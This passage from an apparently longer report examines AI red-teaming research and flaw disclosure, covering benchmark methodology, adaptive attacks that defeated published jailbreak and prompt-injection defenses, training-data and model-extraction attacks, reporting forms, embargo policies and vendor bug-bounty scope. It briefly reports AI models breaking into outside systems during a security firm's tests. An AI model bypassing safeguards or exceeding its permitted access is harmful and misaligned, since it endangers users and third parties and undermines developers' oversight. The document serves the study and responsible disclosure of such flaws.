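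The team excluded models that had helped to create the attacks, since attacks tuned on a model might work unusually well against it. It found one overlap after the test, disclosed it and estimated how much it could have changed the result. The team also disclosed that it could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original attack papers. Possible reasons include different definitions of success and newer models that resist old attacks better.

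Some results remain unexplained despite these precautions. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the grader may have scored their answers incorrectly.

MLCommons published its benchmark's scoring rules and error rates but shared the prompts and attack code only with authorized reviewers. It wanted to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. The benchmark shows that a team can describe its measurements in detail without publishing a usable attack, though most readers have to trust that the reviewers would catch a mistake. Since MLCommons used only known types of attack, its example is less useful to a researcher who has discovered a new one.

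### Do the attacks resemble real ones?

Researchers may also carefully measure an attack that nobody would carry out. Many academic attacks rely on *gradients*, calculations that show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Calculating them normally requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues made this objection in a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team, which included people from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients.

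The objection persists in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites the same lack of evidence. Outsiders cannot see inside such a detector, and its operators do not design it to answer outsiders' queries.

One reply is that attackers may find the same weaknesses more slowly without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that work best. Gradients would then save researchers time in finding a weakness that attackers could find by trial and error. This is plausible, but a researcher should show that trial and error works with a realistic amount of effort.

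The objection applies less to language models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access needed to calculate its gradients, and people write many successful jailbreaks in ordinary language, without using gradients. Researchers still make very different assumptions about what attackers can do, ranging from only typing prompts to tampering with a model's training data.

A paper should state what access, skill and computing power its attack requires, which would help in deciding whether to publish it. If no real attacker could use a method, publishing it carries little risk, but developers have little reason to hurry a defense against it.

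### Red teaming as "security theater"

Developers cite red teaming as evidence that their products are safe, which makes poor red teaming more harmful. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. It concluded that using red teaming to answer every regulatory concern about a model verges on "security theater," measures that reassure people without protecting them.

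All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Organizers published examples of harmful output in only half the cases. They often gave so little detail about repairs that outsiders could not tell whether the problems remained. Paid testers with limited time tended to focus on the easiest ways to make the model misbehave, which left harder problems unexamined.

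Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, while 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone agrees are serious, such as leaks of private information.

These findings come from the first years of commercial chatbots and rely on what companies chose to disclose. Feffer and colleagues did not want developers to stop red teaming, because testers in every exercise had found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They wanted organizers to report which version of a model they tested, who took part, what resources the testers had, and what the organizers were withholding and why.

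By 2025, red teamers themselves were discussing the criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a Microsoft team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts were effective. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

Better testing costs money. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, note that running one broad benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. A norm that required every paper to test on that scale would exclude many independent researchers. Checking a sample of responses by hand is much cheaper, as the $2,500 StrongREJECT experiment showed.

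### Published defenses fail under stronger tests

The best reply to the critics is that an attack can be informative without an accurate success rate. If researchers can defeat a safeguard, attackers with the same resources can do at least as well, so a successful attack sets a lower bound on the system's weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this reasoning. They criticize comparisons between success rates, not the use of red teaming as an "existence proof" of a flaw.

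The same logic makes it much harder to show that a defense works. A failed attack may mean only that nobody has tried the right one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing them had reported attack success rates near zero. The original teams had generally used fixed sets of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defense. When Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defense and gave it ample computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defenses.

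One defense, Spotlighting, marks off trusted text to help a model resist hidden instructions. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist such instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adapted attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect prompt injection. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

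The grader problem is a smaller worry here, because the team checked the successful attacks by hand. A company still cannot tell from the rates how often a defense would fail in ordinary use, because the simulated attackers had large computing budgets and some could see how likely a filter rated each attempt to be an attack. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can block unsophisticated attacks. The criminals whom Hughes and colleagues studied on underground forums mostly used simple jailbreaks, so a filter that fails this test could still stop many of them.

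Researchers had seen the same pattern before chatbots became popular. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year, and showed how to get around seven of them.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their methods, but argued that secrecy would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defenses that only appeared to work. The argument is persuasive here because the team mostly applied known ideas with more care and effort. It is a good reason to name the failed defenses and describe the tests, but a weaker reason to print successful attack prompts, as the paper also does. The prompts help readers check the work, but a company doesn't need them to learn that its defense failed.

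### Fewer papers or better ones?

Rando (2025) made the clearest call for fewer papers in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for a machine learning conference. Rando argued that jailbreaking had become a contest for slightly higher scores, like the competitions once held on the ImageNet image collection. In Rando's account, a typical paper took a known weakness, such as a model's tendency to play a role, and found another fictional scenario that exploited it a little better. Rando advised researchers not to work on new jailbreaks unless they had "a very good reason."

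The post contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Rando writes that security researchers did not publish hundreds of variations after an influential early article on exploiting the flaw. The important later papers described fundamentally different exploits or defenses.

Rando argues on scientific grounds that a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it defeats a system claimed to be robust, reveals a new kind of weakness or examines a new kind of product. A small change that gets around the latest patch does not qualify, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. The argument also matters for misuse, since a minor variation can give attackers a new prompt even though defenders learn almost nothing from it.

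Rando reported several objections from colleagues. One was that authors judge their own work poorly and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Another was that even minor papers can train people who later make important discoveries. Rando largely agreed, but wanted researchers to choose more promising problems whenever possible, because their work might make more difference there. Some colleagues also thought that AI systems were becoming harder to attack. Rando accepted this but attributed most of it to the layers of protection around closed products, which also make the products harder for outsiders to study.

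Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask for better-defined problems in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In earlier research on image classifiers, an attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and an attack succeeded if the model chose the wrong label. Researchers could measure progress exactly but still did not solve the problem in a decade. With language models, an attacker can type anything, and nobody has a precise definition of "harmful." Developers also update their products without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

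They accept two reasons for attack research. One is to expose a flaw that could do real harm, which takes only a convincing demonstration, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. The other is to advance scientific understanding, which requires a narrow problem with clear rules. They want every paper to state which purpose it serves so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. A practical paper would then need a realistic attacker and a harmful result, but not a ranking. A scientific paper would need a fair comparison but might not need to target a commercial product.

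The two proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. As an example of a paper worth writing, Rando gave an attack that systematically defeats a defense called Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues later defeated that defense in every case they tested, using a method that was not fundamentally new. A norm against minor variations would have allowed their paper, but a norm of judging attacks only by how new the technique is might have excluded it.

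## How should a flaw in an AI system be disclosed?

A researcher should usually tell every affected developer privately, agree on a publication date, test the repair, and then publish the finding without the working attack. Software researchers already do this, but AI systems make each step harder. The developer may deny that the behavior is a flaw. The flaw may also appear in only one conversation out of twenty, affect several companies, and persist in a slightly different form after the repair, whereas a software bug usually behaves the same way every time and is removed by a patch.

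### Confirming the flaw

A software researcher can often prove that a bug exists by listing a few steps that crash the program every time. The student who made a chatbot recite novels can't count on this, because chatbots vary their answers and developers change their products without notice. Her jailbreak may work one day and fail the next. The developer can't tell from a single screenshot whether she found a dependable method or got lucky, so she should record how often she tried the prompt and how often it worked.

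*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard flaw report. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the researcher should identify the system, give the time of the test, describe how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the researcher should also state how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts.

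How serious a given failure rate is depends on who is at risk. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations about a certain drug. A person who asks once will probably be fine, but if a million people ask, about 1,000 will get the bad advice. An attacker whose jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts can keep trying, and has an even chance of succeeding within about 700. A developer with good monitoring might notice the attacker long before then, but would have no reason to notice the people asking about the drug.

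The student also has to say what she tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who designed the FLARE-AI reporting form, that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since laws differ by location. A person can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to an open text box.

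### What counts as a flaw, and how serious it is

Software vendors and researchers rarely dispute that a bug that leaks passwords is a problem, but they have more room to disagree about whether it is a problem when a chatbot flatters its users or gives different advice to men and women.

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) thought the word "vulnerability" was part of the problem, because many serious reports of bias in the news and on social media would not qualify as vulnerabilities. They proposed "flaw" instead, defined as any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope the model's designers had set. They also proposed handling flaw reports through *coordinated flaw disclosure*, a process modeled on the one for software.

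Their definition works only if the designers have written down the system's scope. If a company sells a general assistant and never states what it is not for, a researcher has nothing to compare its behavior with. Cattell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to extend their model cards, the documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. An independent panel would settle disputes, and the scope could expand as people found new kinds of problems.

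The FLARE-AI paper's definition compares the behavior with a policy, which may be unwritten. This allows more reports, but the two sides can still disagree about what that policy is. The student has an easy case under either definition, since the chatbot's initial refusal suggests that its developer meant to prevent the recitation. A researcher who reports flattery has a harder case, because the product team may have wanted a friendly chatbot.

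Even when both sides accept that a flaw exists, the developer usually decides how serious it is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, and that a finding one company treats as critical may barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even with those contacts, developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Both report jailbreaks themselves, so they are not neutral, but companies also have a reason to grade findings low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

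Under one proposal, developers would publish their criteria for grading flaws in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Researchers could appeal a grade to an independent expert, and the company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert. The company would also publish statistics on how often it overruled the expert, so that outsiders could see if it habitually graded flaws too low.

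The first step may be a common scale for rating the severity of flaws. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks, written with partner companies. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposed a rating system in November like the one used for software. It would grade a jailbreak by its scope, its ease of use and the capability it gives an attacker.

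Researchers have good reason to report a jailbreak early, before exploring everything it can do. A prompt that makes a chatbot recite a novel endangers nobody, but the same prompt might also get it to give instructions for a weapon. The student who found the prompt would have to ask for those instructions to find out, and the developer can run that test more safely than she can.

### Telling everyone affected

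If the student's jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots, she has several reports to write, and some may go unanswered. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. His email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of why companies don't reply to such reports, because a written record that a company knew of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but nothing shows that it explains xAI's lack of response, which could also be due to an overworked safety team.

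Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public databases of AI incidents. Their forms varied widely in length, and only some accepted anonymous reports.

| Reporting form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
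| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Of the 12 existing reporting systems, nine had a route to public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports. A researcher who broke a company's terms of use to find a flaw therefore often has to admit the violation under their own name to report it. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew that organizations such as CERT/CC could help them.

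Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce and rank each flaw. Short forms bring in more reports, but recipients may have to ask reporters for missing details. Longer forms can also omit important questions. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether a reporter had already published a flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question.

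Eight of the systems coordinated with other organizations in some way, but the team found little evidence that developers passed reports to their competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI tries to solve these problems with one form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case, six of which are compulsory. The reporter can then download the finished report, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases in a format their computers can process automatically.

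The team designed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Some were security researchers who used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. After they complained, the team made the terms clearer and added an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer. This is good evidence that people can use the form. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the organizations it consulted were in North America and Europe.

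Each additional recipient of a report about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which removes one target for attackers, but it cannot control what happens to the copies that dozens of recipients hold. A reporter with a dangerous jailbreak should probably send it only to the affected developers and one coordinator at first, and submit it to public databases later.

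*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and work out who needed them. Many products contain another company's model without telling their users, so an individual researcher may be unable to identify everyone a flaw affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse that would also check who was submitting reports, grade each jailbreak and notify all affected companies and governments at the same time. After the embargo, it would pay the researcher from a fund supported by the developers and publish how long each company took to fix its model. Unlike a reporting form, which can work without anyone's permission, such a clearinghouse would need money and cooperation from the developers, who might be embarrassed by the statistics it published.

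In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member developers had agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it was unclear how the companies were using it. The agreement would probably not cover a jailbreak that makes a model recite novels. The forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists a progress update from February 2026, but in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for public figures on how much the members used the agreement.

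Without a common disclosure date, companies may announce the same issue at different times. In late July 2026, Irregular, a security company, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. The cause was a testing mishap, so the first announcement did not give attackers a new method. If the issue had been a shared jailbreak, the first company to announce it could have exposed the customers of the other three.

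### How long to wait

An embargo is useful if the developer can repair the flaw before attackers find it. AI has made that less likely for ordinary software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the usual 90-day embargo rests on assumptions that no longer hold, including that the person who found a bug is probably the only one who knows about it.

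In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) recommended refusing an embargo on bugs found with AI if it would slow down the repair, and writing the patch in public. Several groups using AI had reported the same software bug while the first report was still under embargo, and Bachmeyer reasoned that a criminal with a similar tool could have found it too and told no one.

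The first half of this argument also applies to jailbreaks, because attackers can automate the search for them. The second half applies poorly, because publicity brings in people who can patch open-source software, but only the developer can retrain a private model or change its filters. Publishing a jailbreak for a private model would bring in more attackers and nobody new to fix it, although it might hurry a developer who had ignored the report. For private models, the likelihood that others will find the same flaw is therefore a better reason for a short embargo than for no embargo.

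Developers of hosted chatbots also have an advantage over software vendors. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. According to The Decoder's headline, the time from patch to working attack is 30 minutes. A company that changes its own chatbot does not have to give anyone the new version. Attackers may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but they learn much less about why. The developer of an open-weight model does not have this advantage, because attackers can download both versions.

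A leak can also break an embargo. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in a programming language that many websites use, and the flaw becomes publicly known a week before the agreed date. If the patch is ready, the language's maintainers can release it immediately, and website owners can restrict access to their sites until they install it.

When a jailbreak leaks, a chatbot's developer may not have a complete fix, but it can still switch off the affected feature, as Cline eventually did with its bug-sorting agent, or block the topics where abuse would be most dangerous. A researcher and a developer who agree on an embargo should therefore also agree on what each will do if the flaw leaks before the embargo ends.

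### Testing a partial repair

Patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a flaw, and they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, therefore advised researchers to emphasize *mitigations*, steps that reduce the harm from a flaw, over patches. Some vendors cannot or will not repair their systems, so their users need to know how to limit the damage.

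People who work on jailbreaks disagree about how much a developer can do within an embargo. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions can be correct, because a filter that recognizes a class of jailbreaks can be ready in weeks and protect people from many attackers, while the tendency that the jailbreaks exploit stays in the model. The filter is usually enough to end the embargo, since waiting for the deeper repair could mean never publishing.

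The researcher then has to check that the filter works, which takes more tests than finding the flaw. Suppose the student's jailbreak worked on 5% of attempts. After the developer announces a fix, she tries the jailbreak 20 times and it fails every time. Even if the developer had changed nothing, there was a 36% chance of that result (0.95²⁰). With 60 failures in a row, the chance falls to about 5%.

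If she wants to know how often the jailbreak might still work, she can use a rule of thumb from statistics. If all *n* attempts fail, she can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. (The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small values of *p*.) After 300 failures, that limit is about 1%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it applies only to the prompts she tried, not to reworded versions an attacker might use.

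A researcher may want to withhold some examples of the flaw from the developer. If she hands over every prompt she has, the developer can block those prompts without repairing anything else, and her test will show a perfect result. Withholding a few similar prompts lets her check whether the repair extends to them. This gives the developer slightly less to work with, so the examples she does share should represent the whole problem.

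### Two attacks on commercial models

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 show how much repairs can differ even when researchers behave similarly. Both teams included Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr.

In July 2023 one team found that an odd but simple instruction could make ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and print text from its training data, including some people's contact details. The team told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on November 28. Soon afterwards, users noticed ChatGPT warning them that the instruction might break its rules. The researchers had already pointed out that blocking an instruction does not repair the weakness behind it. The model had still memorized the text, and another instruction might extract it.

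The second study, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), found that some companies' programming interfaces, which let customers' software query a model, returned enough numerical detail for an outsider to calculate part of the model, an attack known as model extraction. The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variation of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting part of its models, and later deleted the data.

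OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, and the team published its paper in March 2024. The changes were more like a software patch than the ChatGPT repair was, because they restricted the information that the attack depended on. They also took some of the same functions away from honest customers.

The team published its method but, at OpenAI's request, withheld the internal dimension it had recovered for GPT-3.5. Readers could check the mathematics without that number, and attackers could no longer use the method to obtain it. Publishing the number without the method would have revealed OpenAI's secret without teaching other developers anything about the flaw.

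### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put many of these judgments into its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026. The policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently. Transluce wrote it partly to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that requires such a policy.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and widely regarded as undesirable. It must give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm in the near term. A specific technical fix must also be feasible for the developer. Most jailbreaks do not qualify. The exceptions are those connected with severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks usable for such purposes.

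Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to a longer wait and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. The limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same vulnerability and companies that host the affected model.

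Behavioral flaws include flattery, deception, poor responses to people in a mental health crisis, and behaving differently when the model detects a test. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages delusions, publicity may help people choose a safer product, and a criminal gains little from knowing about the flaw.

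Under this policy, a jailbreak that only made a chatbot recite novels would probably be a behavioral flaw. Transluce could publish the result without warning the developer, although it might give notice if a quick fix seemed likely. If the same prompt also made the chatbot help with cyberattacks, it would be a security vulnerability and the 60-day limit would apply. The classification depends on how far the researcher has tested the prompt.

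The requirement that a fix be feasible is hard to apply, because often only the developer knows whether one exists. It also puts some dangerous problems in the more flexible category. For example, the 60-day limit would not apply to a method of prompt injection that nobody knows how to stop. That is defensible, since a deadline does little good when there is no known fix. But it means that Transluce relies on its own judgment in the cases where researchers and developers are most likely to disagree.

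Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, especially if the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can patch everywhere. It may also hold back some attack prompts to test the repair later, and remove personal information. If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, the agreement takes precedence, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. A developer could therefore delay or prevent publication by setting strict terms before the evaluation starts.

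The boldest exception lets Transluce skip the private warning if a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This means Transluce's staff don't have to alert someone who might sue them, and it gives companies a reason to promise better treatment. But it may harm the company's customers. In the earlier worked example, immediately publishing a repairable flaw led to 300 harmful uses, compared with 120 after a private warning. Transluce can reduce that harm by leaving out the working prompt. The exception is optional, and Transluce should use it sparingly, since a small company may lack a safe harbor only because nobody there has thought to write one.

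### Publishing comparisons between models

A 60-day limit makes sense for a single flaw that a developer can repair, but it is poorly suited to a comparison between models. MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, published an essay on this problem, *The patch model is breaking*, in June 2026. In October, Maple and colleagues set out the rules the consortium had applied to its own benchmark. They observe that a benchmark publicly compares systems, whereas an ordinary disclosure reports a single defect. No single repair would make the results safe to publish in full, and all eight models they tested were open-weight, so their developers could not have patched every copy.

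Transluce sets a date for publication and then considers what to leave out. MLCommons decides separately about each kind of information and has no date for publishing the attack prompts. For each type of harm, it considered how severe and reversible the damage could be, whether the material had any lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether they lacked knowledge or physical materials. It assumed it could never take back anything it published, and it judged each release by the worst realistic harm that could follow.

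This standard is stricter than the averages in the worked example. A small chance of a catastrophe might barely change an average, but it dominates a decision based on the worst realistic outcome. The stricter standard is reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, where specialized knowledge may be what an attacker lacks. MLCommons expects never to publish results for these weapons in more detail than a combined figure for all the models. The same standard gives little reason to keep secret a jailbreak that makes a model recite novels, because even the worst outcome is limited.

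In the consortium's consultations, child-safety experts favored publishing each model's scores for material that sexually exploits children. They said that organizations responding to such abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performed. Maple and colleagues expect to publish the scores once they can attach margins of error.

Developers had little power to stop MLCommons from publishing the benchmark. Under the consortium's policy, they could have opted out only if a model's license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Before publication, MLCommons circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts, who could object to an error or a dangerous detail but had no veto.

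A researcher who finds a new kind of attack has a harder decision than MLCommons did, which used known attacks, because other developers may need the method to test whether their own models are vulnerable. If she can identify those developers, she can give them the prompts privately and describe the method publicly in general terms.

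## What do AI companies allow, and what would a safe harbor add?

Large AI developers generally forbid outsiders to jailbreak their models without permission. They reward reports of some other flaws, such as prompt injection. They also pay tens of thousands of dollars for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but only to testers who have been accepted into private programs and signed confidentiality agreements. A safe harbor would let people outside these programs test in good faith without fear that the developer would sue them or close their accounts. It could not protect them from prosecutors or other companies.

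### Which flaws vendors accept

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They selected 264 AI vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, covering nine categories of AI. They then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no channel for reporting a flaw at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies offered little more than an email address.

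Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though 48% of those that provide models did. The team counted how often the policies placed each kind of flaw in scope, meaning the vendor would treat a report of it as valid.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
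| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on small numbers. The 90% for model extraction is nine mentions out of ten, and the 27% for jailbreaking is three out of eleven, so one vendor could change the jailbreaking figure by nine points. Most of the 264 vendors had no written position on either.

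The general pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. Vendors nearly always accept reports of a flaw if their policy defines it by the security goal it violates, such as keeping one customer's data from another. Such flaws were mentioned 32 times in the policies, and vendors accepted them 29 times. Google accepts reports of model extraction because extraction threatens the vendor's own property. Vendors are much less willing to accept reports about a model's output.

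Vendors accept reports of data leaks more consistently than reports of prompt injection, so the name a researcher gives a finding can affect whether they accept it. If hidden instructions make an assistant send a customer's files to a stranger, she should report a data leak and explain that prompt injection caused it.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. *Proactive* vendors (46 companies, 17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, list AI products or flaws in their ordinary policies. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, sent people to a separate channel that paid nothing. *Silent* vendors (115 companies, 44%) give people a way to report security flaws but do not mention AI. *Restrictive* vendors (103 companies, 39%) either reject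 AI reports or have no reporting channel.

The last label makes the industry sound more hostile than it is. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only seven had decided to exclude AI. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor had such a policy, but it had repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code through its coding agent. Researchers still have to guess whether a vendor with such a policy will welcome their reports.

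Vendors that mention AI tend to have better policies in other respects. Of their policies, 67% included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of other vendors' policies, and 65% specified how quickly the vendor would respond, compared with 31%. The team found published rewards for AI flaws in 33 bounty programs. Twenty paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

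The study also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates how common these problems are relative to security breaches that get little publicity. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people who notice a harmful answer have no formal way to report it as a flaw.

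### Why vendors turn jailbreaks away

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven saw the behavior as normal for a model. Five said nobody could reproduce the results reliably, four considered the risk low, and two had no way to patch the problem.

One of Google's two arguments about jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session." This is reasonable for the student whose chatbot recited novels, because she put no other customer in danger. It is a poor argument about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the weapon could be used on people outside the conversation.

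Google also argues that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI similarly wrote that problems with a model's behavior are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Bounty programs pay for each new flaw, so a company that rewarded every jailbreak might have to pay for endless variations on a weakness it already knows about. This is a good reason not to pay for jailbreaks, but it is a weaker reason to refuse reports of them, and it doesn't justify punishing the people who send those reports.

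### What the largest developers forbid and pay for

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing its safeguards, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic." The policy's rules on breaking into computer systems and on surveillance make exceptions for authorized security research, which help a customer who uses Claude to test a network. The rule against jailbreaking has no such exception, so someone who wants to jailbreak Claude itself needs Anthropic's permission first.

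Anthropic may warn a user, limit her access, or suspend or close her account on suspicion of a violation alone. Triggering an automatic block does not by itself count as a violation, but this helps people who do it by accident more than a researcher who repeats a jailbreak 300 times to measure how often it works. If she loses her account, the policy also forbids her from opening another to get around the ban.

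The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bug bounty rewards reports of flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic provides an email address for reporting them. Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through a separate private program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of dangerous biological questions. Testers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and filters. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This is much stricter than Anthropic's public bounty, which lets researchers publish after coordinating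 with the company.

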